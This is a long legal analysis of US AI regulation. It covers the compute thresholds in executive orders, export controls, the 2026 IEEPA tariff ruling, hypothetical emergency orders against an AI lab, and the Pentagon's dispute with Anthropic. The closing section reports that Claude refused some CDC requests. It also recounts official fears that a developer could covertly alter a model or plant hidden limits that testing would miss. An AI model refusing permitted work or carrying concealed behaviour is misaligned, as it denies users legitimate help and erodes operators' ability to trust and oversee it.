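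The proposed rule would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for hacking. Commerce could have restricted or banned service to particular customers or countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal left Commerce to define a large model later. Until then, under Biden's order, a model counted as large if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a single cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

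The Record reported that cloud companies opposed the rule because of its cost and predicted that skilled hackers would use fake identities to get past the checks. Yet Bullock and colleagues found the rule far less controversial than the training reports. The two accounts are compatible because the companies objected to the expense, while few people disputed the president's power to regulate dealings with foreigners.

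When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs but left his own 2021 order in place. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule Commerce proposed under the 2021 order as not final. Commerce appears to have gone no further with the rule, nearly six years and two changes of president after Trump asked for it, and the order has not yet made any cloud company check its customers.

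Officials and lawmakers have since turned to export law to close the same gap. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend ECRA to remote access, though it still needed Senate approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In November 2026 BIS restricted the export of chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

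### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. A developer would need a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse licenses for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies based in the United States or eighteen allied countries could move weights to most places without applying each time.

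The rule did not restrict API access, so a developer could keep selling its model's answers worldwide. It also did not cover open-weight models. The EAR generally exempts anything already published, and Bullock and colleagues had pointed out that this exemption lets export controls avoid the First Amendment problems that defeated the encryption rules. Commerce also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreigners could download the open model instead.

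Critics focused on how many countries the rule covered. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution complained in Reason of "byzantine" limits on about 150 countries, including India and Brazil. Mittelsteadt told the magazine that every existing model was still below the threshold for weights, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released that February, above it. Outsiders have to estimate a closed model's training compute unless the developer discloses it, and the government had just given up the reports that would have included that figure.

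Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It acted amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The text remained in the regulations after the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a rule repealing parts of it for White House review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew that rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally repeal the text until November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government had never enforced the original rule.

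For 18 months, the regulation stayed on the books although exporters had been promised that it did not apply. Parts of it restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes confusion over whether those parts were still valid. BIS eventually deleted the entry for model weights but kept some of the chip provisions, including one that extends American controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

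The Diffusion Rule rested on a permanent statute, ECRA, but ECRA lets BIS control technologies without requiring it to control any particular one. The statute also exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for making regulations, which let Biden's officials issue the rule in their last week and made it easy for Trump's officials to drop it. As a result, the rule was no safer a basis for an exporter's plans than an executive order.

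### Limits on investment in Chinese AI

On August 9, 2023, Biden declared an emergency under IEEPA over the progress of "countries of concern" in military and surveillance technology. He named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He was concerned mainly about the help American investors provide along with their money, such as management advice, introductions and a reputation that attracts other backers, because China could find the money elsewhere.

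The Treasury's rules took effect on January 2, 2025, and cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing AI meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if it learns mainly from biological sequences. They may invest in a company developing any other model trained with more than 10²³ operations, but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing the deal. Buying publicly traded shares remains lawful.

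These duties are less demanding than OFAC's strict liability rules, because they apply only to an investor who knows, or has reason to know, the relevant facts. An investor still has to ask what the company is building and how much computing power it plans to use. The Treasury can impose IEEPA's penalties on violators and force them to sell their stakes.

On his first day back in office, Trump asked the Treasury to review whether to change or replace Biden's order and whether its controls were strong enough. The training reports had received no such review. A month later, his administration said it was considering wider limits covering fields such as biotechnology and hypersonic flight.

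Many in Congress had wanted to limit investment in Chinese technology before Biden acted. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require notice of such investments, but negotiators left the measure out of that year's defense act. A December 2024 spending package included another version, which was dropped when the package collapsed. Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the defense act for 2026.

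The statute gave the program express congressional authority but did not immediately change its rules, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The existing compute thresholds stay in force until the Treasury writes new rules, which it must do within 450 days, by March 2027. The statute adds countries such as Russia and Iran, and technologies such as hypersonic systems, to the program. Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025) notes that the statute applies to people who "knowingly" take part in a covered deal, so Congress kept a fault-based standard.

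Congress placed the new investment limits in the DPA, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Biden had used the same law to require the training reports, but he relied on a general power to collect information, whereas Congress wrote the investment program into the text.

A president can no longer end the investment program by revoking an order or letting an emergency lapse, and abolishing it would require Congress. The Treasury has considerable freedom to decide how strict the program is, and Hogan Lovells expects that some parts could become narrower, depending on the new rules. A future administration that disliked the program could raise the thresholds or leave it unenforced, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

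### What lawyers expected in July 2024

The Institute for Law and AI published its memorandum when the requirement to report training was in force, the cloud rule was a recent proposal, and the Diffusion Rule did not yet exist. It remains the fullest survey of which existing powers could help the government oversee frontier models. Bullock and colleagues compared those powers with what a complete system would need to track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. They said at the outset that existing law could not support such a system, and that a president should not create one without Congress.

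They then ranked the powers that might partly serve this purpose. The DPA, export controls and IEEPA came first, followed by conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. More remote possibilities ranked lower, such as a 1934 law that might let a president shut down computers in an emergency. They estimated how likely the government was to use each power, but not whether the government would win in court, because that would depend on the details.

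The memorandum's forecast for export controls was its most accurate. It predicted new uses "in the near future", and the Diffusion Rule followed six months later. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government applied export controls directly to two American models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The memorandum also described the is-informed letter, which BIS had used in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China without a license.

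The forecast for the DPA was less accurate. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was reasonably likely to make further use of its information powers, but Trump ended the main existing use within six months. They also doubted that any president would use the Act's power over contracts and supplies to hold back dangerous models, because past administrations had used it to speed up production. They have been right about this so far. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA in 2026, it wanted to make the company supply its technology.

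They were cautious about IEEPA, predicting only that presidents "may" use it further. They sketched a partial licensing system in which an American developer would have to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and a foreign developer before selling them in the United States. No president has tried this. They also warned that the Berman Amendment might protect model weights from regulation under IEEPA.

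The government later took two of the lesser steps they predicted, but for different purposes. They expected it to attach safety conditions to federal contracts. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to put conditions on the language models they buy, but those conditions concerned political bias. They also thought the Federal Trade Commission might use its power to conduct industry studies to track how companies develop AI. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children.

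The memorandum was better at identifying what the law allowed than at predicting which measures would last, though prediction was not its main subject. A footnote on the cloud rule still helps explain what happened later. It noted that presidents have more legal freedom when they act against foreigners, and that keeping advanced AI from China had bipartisan support that domestic AI rules lacked.

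### Why the investment limits survived and the training reports did not

Biden issued the two orders less than three months apart, and both used compute thresholds. They differed most clearly in whom they regulated. The investment order restricted American money going to Chinese developers, and Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) attributes that order's codification to a bipartisan consensus formed over several years. The other order's reporting requirements for AI training put American developers under federal supervision, which Trump had campaigned against.

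Biden's 2024 use of IEEPA to restrict China's and other adversaries' access to Americans' sensitive personal data also fits this explanation. The Justice Department finished the rules in the last weeks of his term, and Trump's officials let them take effect in April 2025. *DOJ Regulation to Protect Americans’ Personal Data Takes Effect* (Baker, Palmieri and Bryant, 2025) describes this as a show of continuity between administrations.

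The cost to businesses explains only part of the record. American venture investment in China had fallen a long way before the limits on it began, so the limits took little business from anyone. The Diffusion Rule also had China as a main target, but it threatened chip sales in most of the world, and both chipmakers and friendly governments lobbied against it. The training reports, however, added little expense for the handful of rich companies they covered, which already ran most of the tests. Opponents objected mainly to the principle of federal oversight, so a lighter version would probably not have satisfied them.

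The legal form of the measures had a limited effect on how easily they could be undone. The training reports were easier to end than the investment program because they had no final regulations, while the investment program had them by January 2025. But the investment regulations depended on the national emergency Biden had declared, so Trump could have ended them almost as easily. The Diffusion Rule was a published regulation under a permanent law, and the Trump administration still dropped it.

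These comparisons involve only a few measures and one handover, from a Democrat to a Republican. Except for the cloud order, which Biden kept and expanded but did not finish, they cannot show how a Democratic president would treat Republican rules on AI. Party positions can also change. The administration that ended reports on American models in 2025 was restricting two American models by June 2026, after officials had become alarmed by their abilities.

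Even with wide support, the investment limits took 28 months to go from executive order to statute. The emergency power was useful because it kept rules in place while Congress argued over its own version. A president who used it the same way for the training of American models would first have to identify a foreign threat and a foreign interest. The wait for a statute could then be longer, since no bill on that subject has come close to 91 votes in the Senate.

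## The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling and the limits of IEEPA

In February 2026, the Supreme Court issued a major ruling on the reach of IEEPA, holding by six votes to three that the law does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had been the first president to use it for that purpose. The orders on AI training, cloud customers and investment never led to such a ruling, but the justices' reasoning in the tariff case suggests how they might treat an emergency order against an American AI laboratory.

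### Tariffs on nearly every country

On February 1, 2025, Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing emergencies that mostly concerned illegal drugs. He set the tariffs at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods, then doubled the Chinese rate a month later. On April 2 he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and set tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner. The rates kept changing. Within about a week he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent, bringing the total on most of them to 145 percent.

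Two small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff cases. Both courts ruled against the tariffs, and an appeals court agreed with the trade court. But the judges paused their rulings during the litigation, so importers kept paying. They had paid about $129 billion by December 10, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential Refunds of Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). Customs and Border Protection later estimated the total at $166 billion.

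On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two tariff cases together in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It struck down the tariffs in one case and ordered the other, the Washington suit that gave the decision its name, dismissed because it belonged in the trade court.

### Why six justices rejected the tariffs

IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that a tariff is one way to regulate imports. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, answered that Congress does not use "regulate" that way. Many statutes let an agency regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that word includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates stock trading, for instance, but the government conceded that the agency may not tax trades. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution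 forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

The government also argued that a president who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. A president can therefore use IEEPA to bar Americans from using a foreign AI service, if the Berman Amendment permits it, but probably can't charge them a fee for using it.

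The six justices agreed on that point but divided over the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear wording from Congress before they read a statute as giving the executive a power of great economic or political importance.

| Justices | Tariffs under IEEPA | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, and IEEPA is not clear enough |
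| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs |

Roberts thought the major questions doctrine clearly applied to the tariffs. The government had pointed to projections that they would cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion, far more than the $430 billion in student debt that the Court had stopped Biden from canceling in 2023. In IEEPA's almost fifty years, no earlier president had used it to impose tariffs. If the government was right, a president could claim that power by declaring an emergency, and Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take it back. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine.

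Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, and they disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress by requiring it to speak precisely when it gives away a major power. Barrett considers it part of ordinary interpretation, because a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. In her view, Congress can delegate such a decision without saying so explicitly, if other clues show that it meant to.

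Elena Kagan reached her conclusion without the major questions doctrine, which she has long criticized for overriding broad powers Congress meant to grant. She instead compared the disputed phrase, "regulate ... importation", with the rest of IEEPA's list of powers. The list combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven objects, such as "use" and "transfer", to allow 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so import quotas and quarantines would resemble them but a tariff would not. Kagan added that whenever Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has mentioned tariffs explicitly and limited their size, duration or procedure. Ketanji Brown Jackson also relied on the committee reports behind IEEPA, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

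Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports. Richard Nixon had imposed a 10 percent surcharge in 1971, an appeals court had upheld it under IEEPA's predecessor, and Congress had used the same words in IEEPA in 1977. Kavanaugh supports the major questions doctrine in domestic cases but argued that it should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion and the Court had never applied it. He counted six justices against using it in such cases, since Kagan's group rejects the doctrine and the dissenters would not apply it in foreign affairs, and he called the matter an open question.

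Gorsuch took a position between Roberts and Kavanaugh. He accepted that the doctrine may have less force where a president has overlapping constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. But the government had conceded that presidents have no power of their own over peacetime tariffs.

### Refunds and replacement tariffs

The Court did not say what should happen to the money already collected. Anderson's *As US Customs refines its tariff refund system* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered Customs to let every importer that had paid the tariffs apply for a refund. The government objected that only the companies that had filed the more than 2,500 lawsuits over the tariffs were entitled to refunds. Customs nevertheless opened an online refund system in April, and according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in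 tariff refunds* (2026), it had returned about $100 billion, including interest, by July 31.

The dispute over refunds for other importers continued. In August, government lawyers argued that Eaton had overstepped his authority by ordering refunds for companies that never sued (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). In November, lawyers for a class of importers asked for automatic refunds for all eligible importers (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026).

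Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. The Congressional Research Service notes that government lawyers had earlier told the appeals court that Section 122 had no obvious application to the trade deficits behind the emergency.

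The replacement tariffs were due to expire on July 24, 2026, and Congress seemed unlikely to extend them, according to *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026). The administration planned to move to Section 301 of the same act, which has no 150-day limit but requires a finding that a particular country trades unfairly. In July, Trump used it to put 25 percent tariffs on some Brazilian goods. Monthly tariff revenue had fallen from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026.

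The ruling made it harder for Trump to impose tariffs quickly and flexibly, but he could rebuild much of his tariff policy under several other tariff laws. A president who lost a case over AI training would have fewer alternatives. Export controls could restrict sales abroad, but no similar set of laws lets a president stop a company from training a model in the United States.

### A ruling about taxes, or a warning

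On a narrow reading, *Learning Resources* is a case about taxes. Roberts wrote that the Court was deciding only whether the power to regulate imports includes tariffs, and he declined to define the rest of that power. He described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA, so asset freezes, embargoes and bans on foreign services remain available. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks the case even weakened the major questions doctrine. He argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests the result would have been different without the doctrine, and that Barrett's support for the doctrine is now nominal at best.

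Others take the case as a warning against basing regulatory programs on emergency law. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) tells companies that they can now raise the major questions doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions, and that showing no earlier president used the power in the same way helps their case. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* says the ruling weakened the old assumption that a president may fill any gaps in a trade statute. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that American courts now have to do more to restrain unilateral tariffs because the World Trade Organization can no longer reliably enforce its rules.

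Gorsuch's concurrence is the best support for the broad reading. He wrote that laws which survive the legislative process "tend to endure", so people can plan around them, while rules made by one official can change from day to day. US tariff rates on Chinese goods changed this way in April 2025. An AI developer deciding whether to spend several years building a data center also needs stable rules.

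The narrow reading is probably the better guide to ordinary sanctions, which resemble what presidents have done under IEEPA since 1979. Only three justices applied the major questions doctrine, so the ruling does not make it binding in foreign affairs. The broad reading deserves more weight for a new kind of program. Kagan rejected the doctrine but still ruled against the tariffs partly because no president had claimed the power before and the power had no limits. Gorsuch teased her for borrowing these points from the doctrine she opposes. A challenger who could make the same points about an AI order might win over both Kagan's group and the three justices who applied the doctrine.

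### What judges still leave to presidents

None of the six justices in the majority considered whether drug trafficking or the trade deficit was an emergency. The challengers had argued that the tariffs did not address an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, and the government had claimed that courts could not review the emergency declaration at all, but the Court decided the case on other grounds. Kavanaugh dismissed the challengers' argument as insubstantial. A federal judge in Massachusetts went further in a 1986 suit by opponents of Ronald Reagan's embargo on Nicaragua, ruling that courts could not decide whether Nicaragua threatened the United States.

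Judges are somewhat more willing to ask whether a measure deals with the emergency a president has declared, as IEEPA requires. In May 2025 the trade court held that the drug tariffs failed this test. The judges reasoned that taxing lawful imports might put pressure on foreign governments but did nothing directly about smuggled drugs. The appeals court ruled against the tariffs for a different reason, and the Supreme Court did not discuss whether they dealt with the emergency, so that question remains unsettled.

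*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) has long been the leading example of a court reading the president's IEEPA powers broadly. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, claimed it was owed about $3.4 million for work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant, and had persuaded a court to hold Iranian assets until the claim was settled. To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter agreed to release such assets and send claims against Iran to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the release under IEEPA, which lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer.

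The justices then found that IEEPA did not authorize the other half of the bargain, the suspension of the firm's lawsuit, but they upheld it because presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments for generations and Congress had accepted the practice. Kavanaugh cited this as proof that a president does not need explicit statutory language in foreign affairs. Roberts answered that the decision was "exceedingly narrow" and had no bearing on tariffs, and Gorsuch attributed it partly to the president's own power to make agreements with other countries. The decision could offer little support for an AI order, since Congress has no comparable history of letting presidents stop American companies from developing a product.

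Judges may protect Americans whose speech an emergency order restricts, even when they accept the emergency itself. In February 2025 Trump declared his second emergency over the International Criminal Court, and the government sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans who gave Khan's office evidence or legal advice risked fines and prison. Matthew Smith, who runs a human rights group, and Akila Radhakrishnan, a lawyer, stopped their work with the office and sued in Maine. That July, Judge Nancy Torresen blocked the government from enforcing the order against them. She found that the order probably violated the First Amendment, because it covered help with cases that had nothing to do with the United States or its allies. A federal judge in New York also ruled for two American law professors on speech grounds.

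These rulings protected the people who had sued but left the emergency and the sanctions on the court's officials in place. A similar ruling for an AI researcher might let that person publish or teach while the rest of an emergency program stayed in force.

### An order to stop training at home

Suppose a president declares an emergency over advanced AI and uses IEEPA to forbid an American laboratory from starting any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and the laboratory sues. The laboratory trains its models in Texas on its own computers. A foreign fund holds 8 percent of its shares, a third of its revenue comes from abroad, and many of its researchers are foreign citizens.

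The president can invoke IEEPA only against a threat that comes substantially from abroad. If officials fear that the model itself will escape human control, the threat is a domestic one, from Texas. A careful order would instead cite the risk that foreign spies will steal the weights, and judges would probably accept that finding. The laboratory could still argue that stopping all training does not deal with theft, since the government could require better security. The trade court's ruling on the drug-trafficking tariffs would support that argument, although other courts need not follow it.

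The laboratory's strongest argument concerns property. IEEPA reaches only property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the government would have to find one in the training run:

- **Investors.** The foreign fund owns shares in the company, and the Supreme Court said in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that a shareholder does not thereby own a company's assets. The government would answer that IEEPA covers "any interest", and that in 2002 an appeals court let it freeze an American charity whose money was meant to benefit foreigners. But if a small shareholding were enough, a president could control almost every large company in the country.
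- **Customers.** A contract to supply a foreign customer is property in which the customer has an interest. The president could cancel it, but that would not stop a training run that serves no particular contract.
- **Staff.** Foreign researchers have an interest in their pay and perhaps in shares. They do not own the computers or the weights.

OFAC's broad definition of property would help the government less than it once would have, because judges no longer have to defer to it, as the Tornado Cash ruling showed. The laboratory could also weaken the government's case by buying out the foreign fund.

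The government would have much less trouble with the list of actions IEEPA authorizes. It lost the tariff case because taxing is not on that list, but the law plainly lets a president "prohibit" the "use" of property. If a court found a foreign interest in the computers or the model, an order to stop using them for training would be one of the 99 actions Justice Kagan counted in the statute.

The Berman Amendment would probably not help the laboratory either, because it protects the import and export of informational materials, and a training run in Texas involves neither. The laboratory might have an argument if the order kept it from buying foreign books or data, or if officials admitted they were trying to stop it from publishing the finished weights abroad.

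The laboratory could make a stronger argument under the First Amendment, that training is a necessary step toward producing and publishing text, much as a newspaper needs a press. The government would have a good answer, because a limit on computing power does not single out any idea, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the test that the TikTok law passed. The government would be more likely to pass that test if the order left researchers free to publish papers and code.

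The major questions doctrine would then matter a great deal to Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett. No president has used IEEPA to stop an American company from making a product at home, and a ban on large training runs would affect an enormous industry. The government could not rely much on the president's own constitutional powers either. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

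The other justices would also have reasons to doubt the order. Kagan would probably ask whether Congress would naturally put a power over domestic research in a law about foreign property. Jackson could cite the Senate committee's 1977 assurance that IEEPA would not cover purely domestic transactions. Kavanaugh defended the tariffs as a matter of foreign affairs and stressed that they did not apply to goods made in America, which would count against this order. Thomas defended them separately because he considers importing a privilege rather than a core private right, but a company's use of its own computers looks more like a core right.

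The order would therefore probably fail in court, most likely for lack of a foreign interest, but it could have large effects before then. The tariffs stayed in force for about a year after the first announcement, although every court that reached a decision on them had ruled against the government. Judges might be even slower to block a training ban if officials presented classified evidence of imminent danger. Importers could get their money back with interest, but if a laboratory won its case after a year's halt, no court could restore any lead it had lost to a competitor.

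### An order to cut off foreign customers

Now suppose the president lets the laboratory train any model it likes but forbids it to sell access to anyone abroad. The declared threat is that foreign criminals and governments will use the model for cyberattacks. This threat comes from abroad, and ending foreign access deals with it directly. The canceled subscriptions are contracts with foreigners, so the government doesn't need to find a foreign interest among the laboratory's shareholders. And presidents have always used IEEPA to prohibit transactions.

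The Berman Amendment is the main legal threat to this order, because a model's answers are mostly text and the laboratory sends them across a border. The government could argue that the order targets only hacking. That argument might succeed under Judge Nichols's reading of the amendment in the TikTok case, but not under Judge Beetlestone's. The government could also rely on the Treasury rule that denies protection to material that does not yet exist when a deal is made, though neither argument is certain to work.

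A First Amendment claim would have to come mainly from the laboratory or other Americans, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The laboratory could claim its own right to communicate with foreigners, as Smith and Radhakrishnan did, but its case would be weaker than theirs if a court regarded its model's answers as the output of a commercial tool. An order that also cut off foreigners living in the United States would be easier to attack, because they have First Amendment rights.

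The major questions doctrine would matter less than in the training case, because presidents have repeatedly barred Americans from selling services to particular countries. A ban on sales to the whole world would go well beyond any of those embargoes and could cost the laboratory a third of its revenue, so Roberts might still ask for clearer authority. A ban limited to a few hostile countries would raise little doubt under the doctrine.

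The order against foreign customers is much more likely to stand, especially if it names particular countries and describes specific misuse. But it would do less about the most dangerous models, because the laboratory could still train them in Texas and sell them to anyone in the United States, and a thief who stole the weights could use them without being a customer.

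## The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

An emergency order against an American laboratory would need a foreign threat and a foreign interest. In February 2026 the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under laws that require neither. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" under two procurement statutes. Neither label relied on a declared emergency. The lawsuits show how judges review a national-security measure against a single AI developer. Two courts considered nearly the same events and reached opposite results.

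### What each side wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive hacking, for example, but they forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

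In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude's use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth held that the law and the military chain of command decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto.

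The two men met on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He did not carry out the DPA threat.

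### What the DPA could compel

The DPA lets the president make companies accept government orders, even unwillingly, and put them first. A separate power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance. In March 2020, Trump used the Act to make General Motors prioritize ventilators.

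The Pentagon could probably have used the Defense Production Act to keep its access to Claude if Anthropic had tried to stop supplying it. An order for the same model on the same terms would resemble what the government has demanded of military suppliers since the Korean War.

Hegseth's demand for different terms is a harder case. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were among its regular terms, and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, or relied instead on the allocation power, which the president may use on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires.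 Presidents have rarely used that power since the 1950s, so neither side would have had much precedent to cite.

Much would also have depended on what the order required Anthropic to do. The two limits on the version of Claude built for national security agencies existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor block a use. Canceling the clauses would have taken no engineering. But if the model refused a task, the Pentagon would have needed a new model, because Anthropic cannot patch a trained model the way companies patch ordinary software.

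An order to train a model without safeguards would have gone well beyond putting one customer ahead of another. Trump's 2020 order to General Motors also involved a product the company had not made before, ventilators, but it had already started the work when the order came. Anthropic could have objected under the First Amendment to training a model on values it rejects. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs might also have wanted clearer authorization from Congress. An order to the company could not have stopped its researchers from resigning.

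The power to compel orders may also have expired in September 2025, when the Act's renewal ran out. Trump was still issuing determinations under the Act the following April, but it is unclear whether this power has stayed in force continuously or is in force now. If it lapsed, a president could not easily use IEEPA to continue it, as presidents did with export controls, because an order to an American company to serve the American military involves no obvious foreign interest.

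### Two labels from two statutes

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Both laws he used let the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain purchases after finding in writing that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in whom they cover and where a company can sue.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
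|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where to sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

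Neither law authorizes what Hegseth announced on February 27, a ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and anyone who supplies the military.

### Whether the Pentagon could rely on Claude

The government's argument is based on the military's need for tools that work when commanders call on them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the argument in a four-page memo on March 2, writing that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation.

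Michael based this partly on Anthropic's conduct. He stated in court papers that its leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. In 2025, Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

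This argument applies even if Anthropic is acting in good faith. A supplier with sincere moral objections may be harder to rely on than a greedy one, because the Pentagon cannot resolve those objections with money. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His concern was the uncertainty that follows when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

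Anthropic replied with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down inside the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Amodei had told officials that he did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic then helped adapt to the agency's work.

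The government then changed its argument. According to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law&Crime, Hegseth now said his "true concern" was that the company would secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, and that testing might miss them. This is much harder to disprove, since nobody can test everything a model might do. But the same is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

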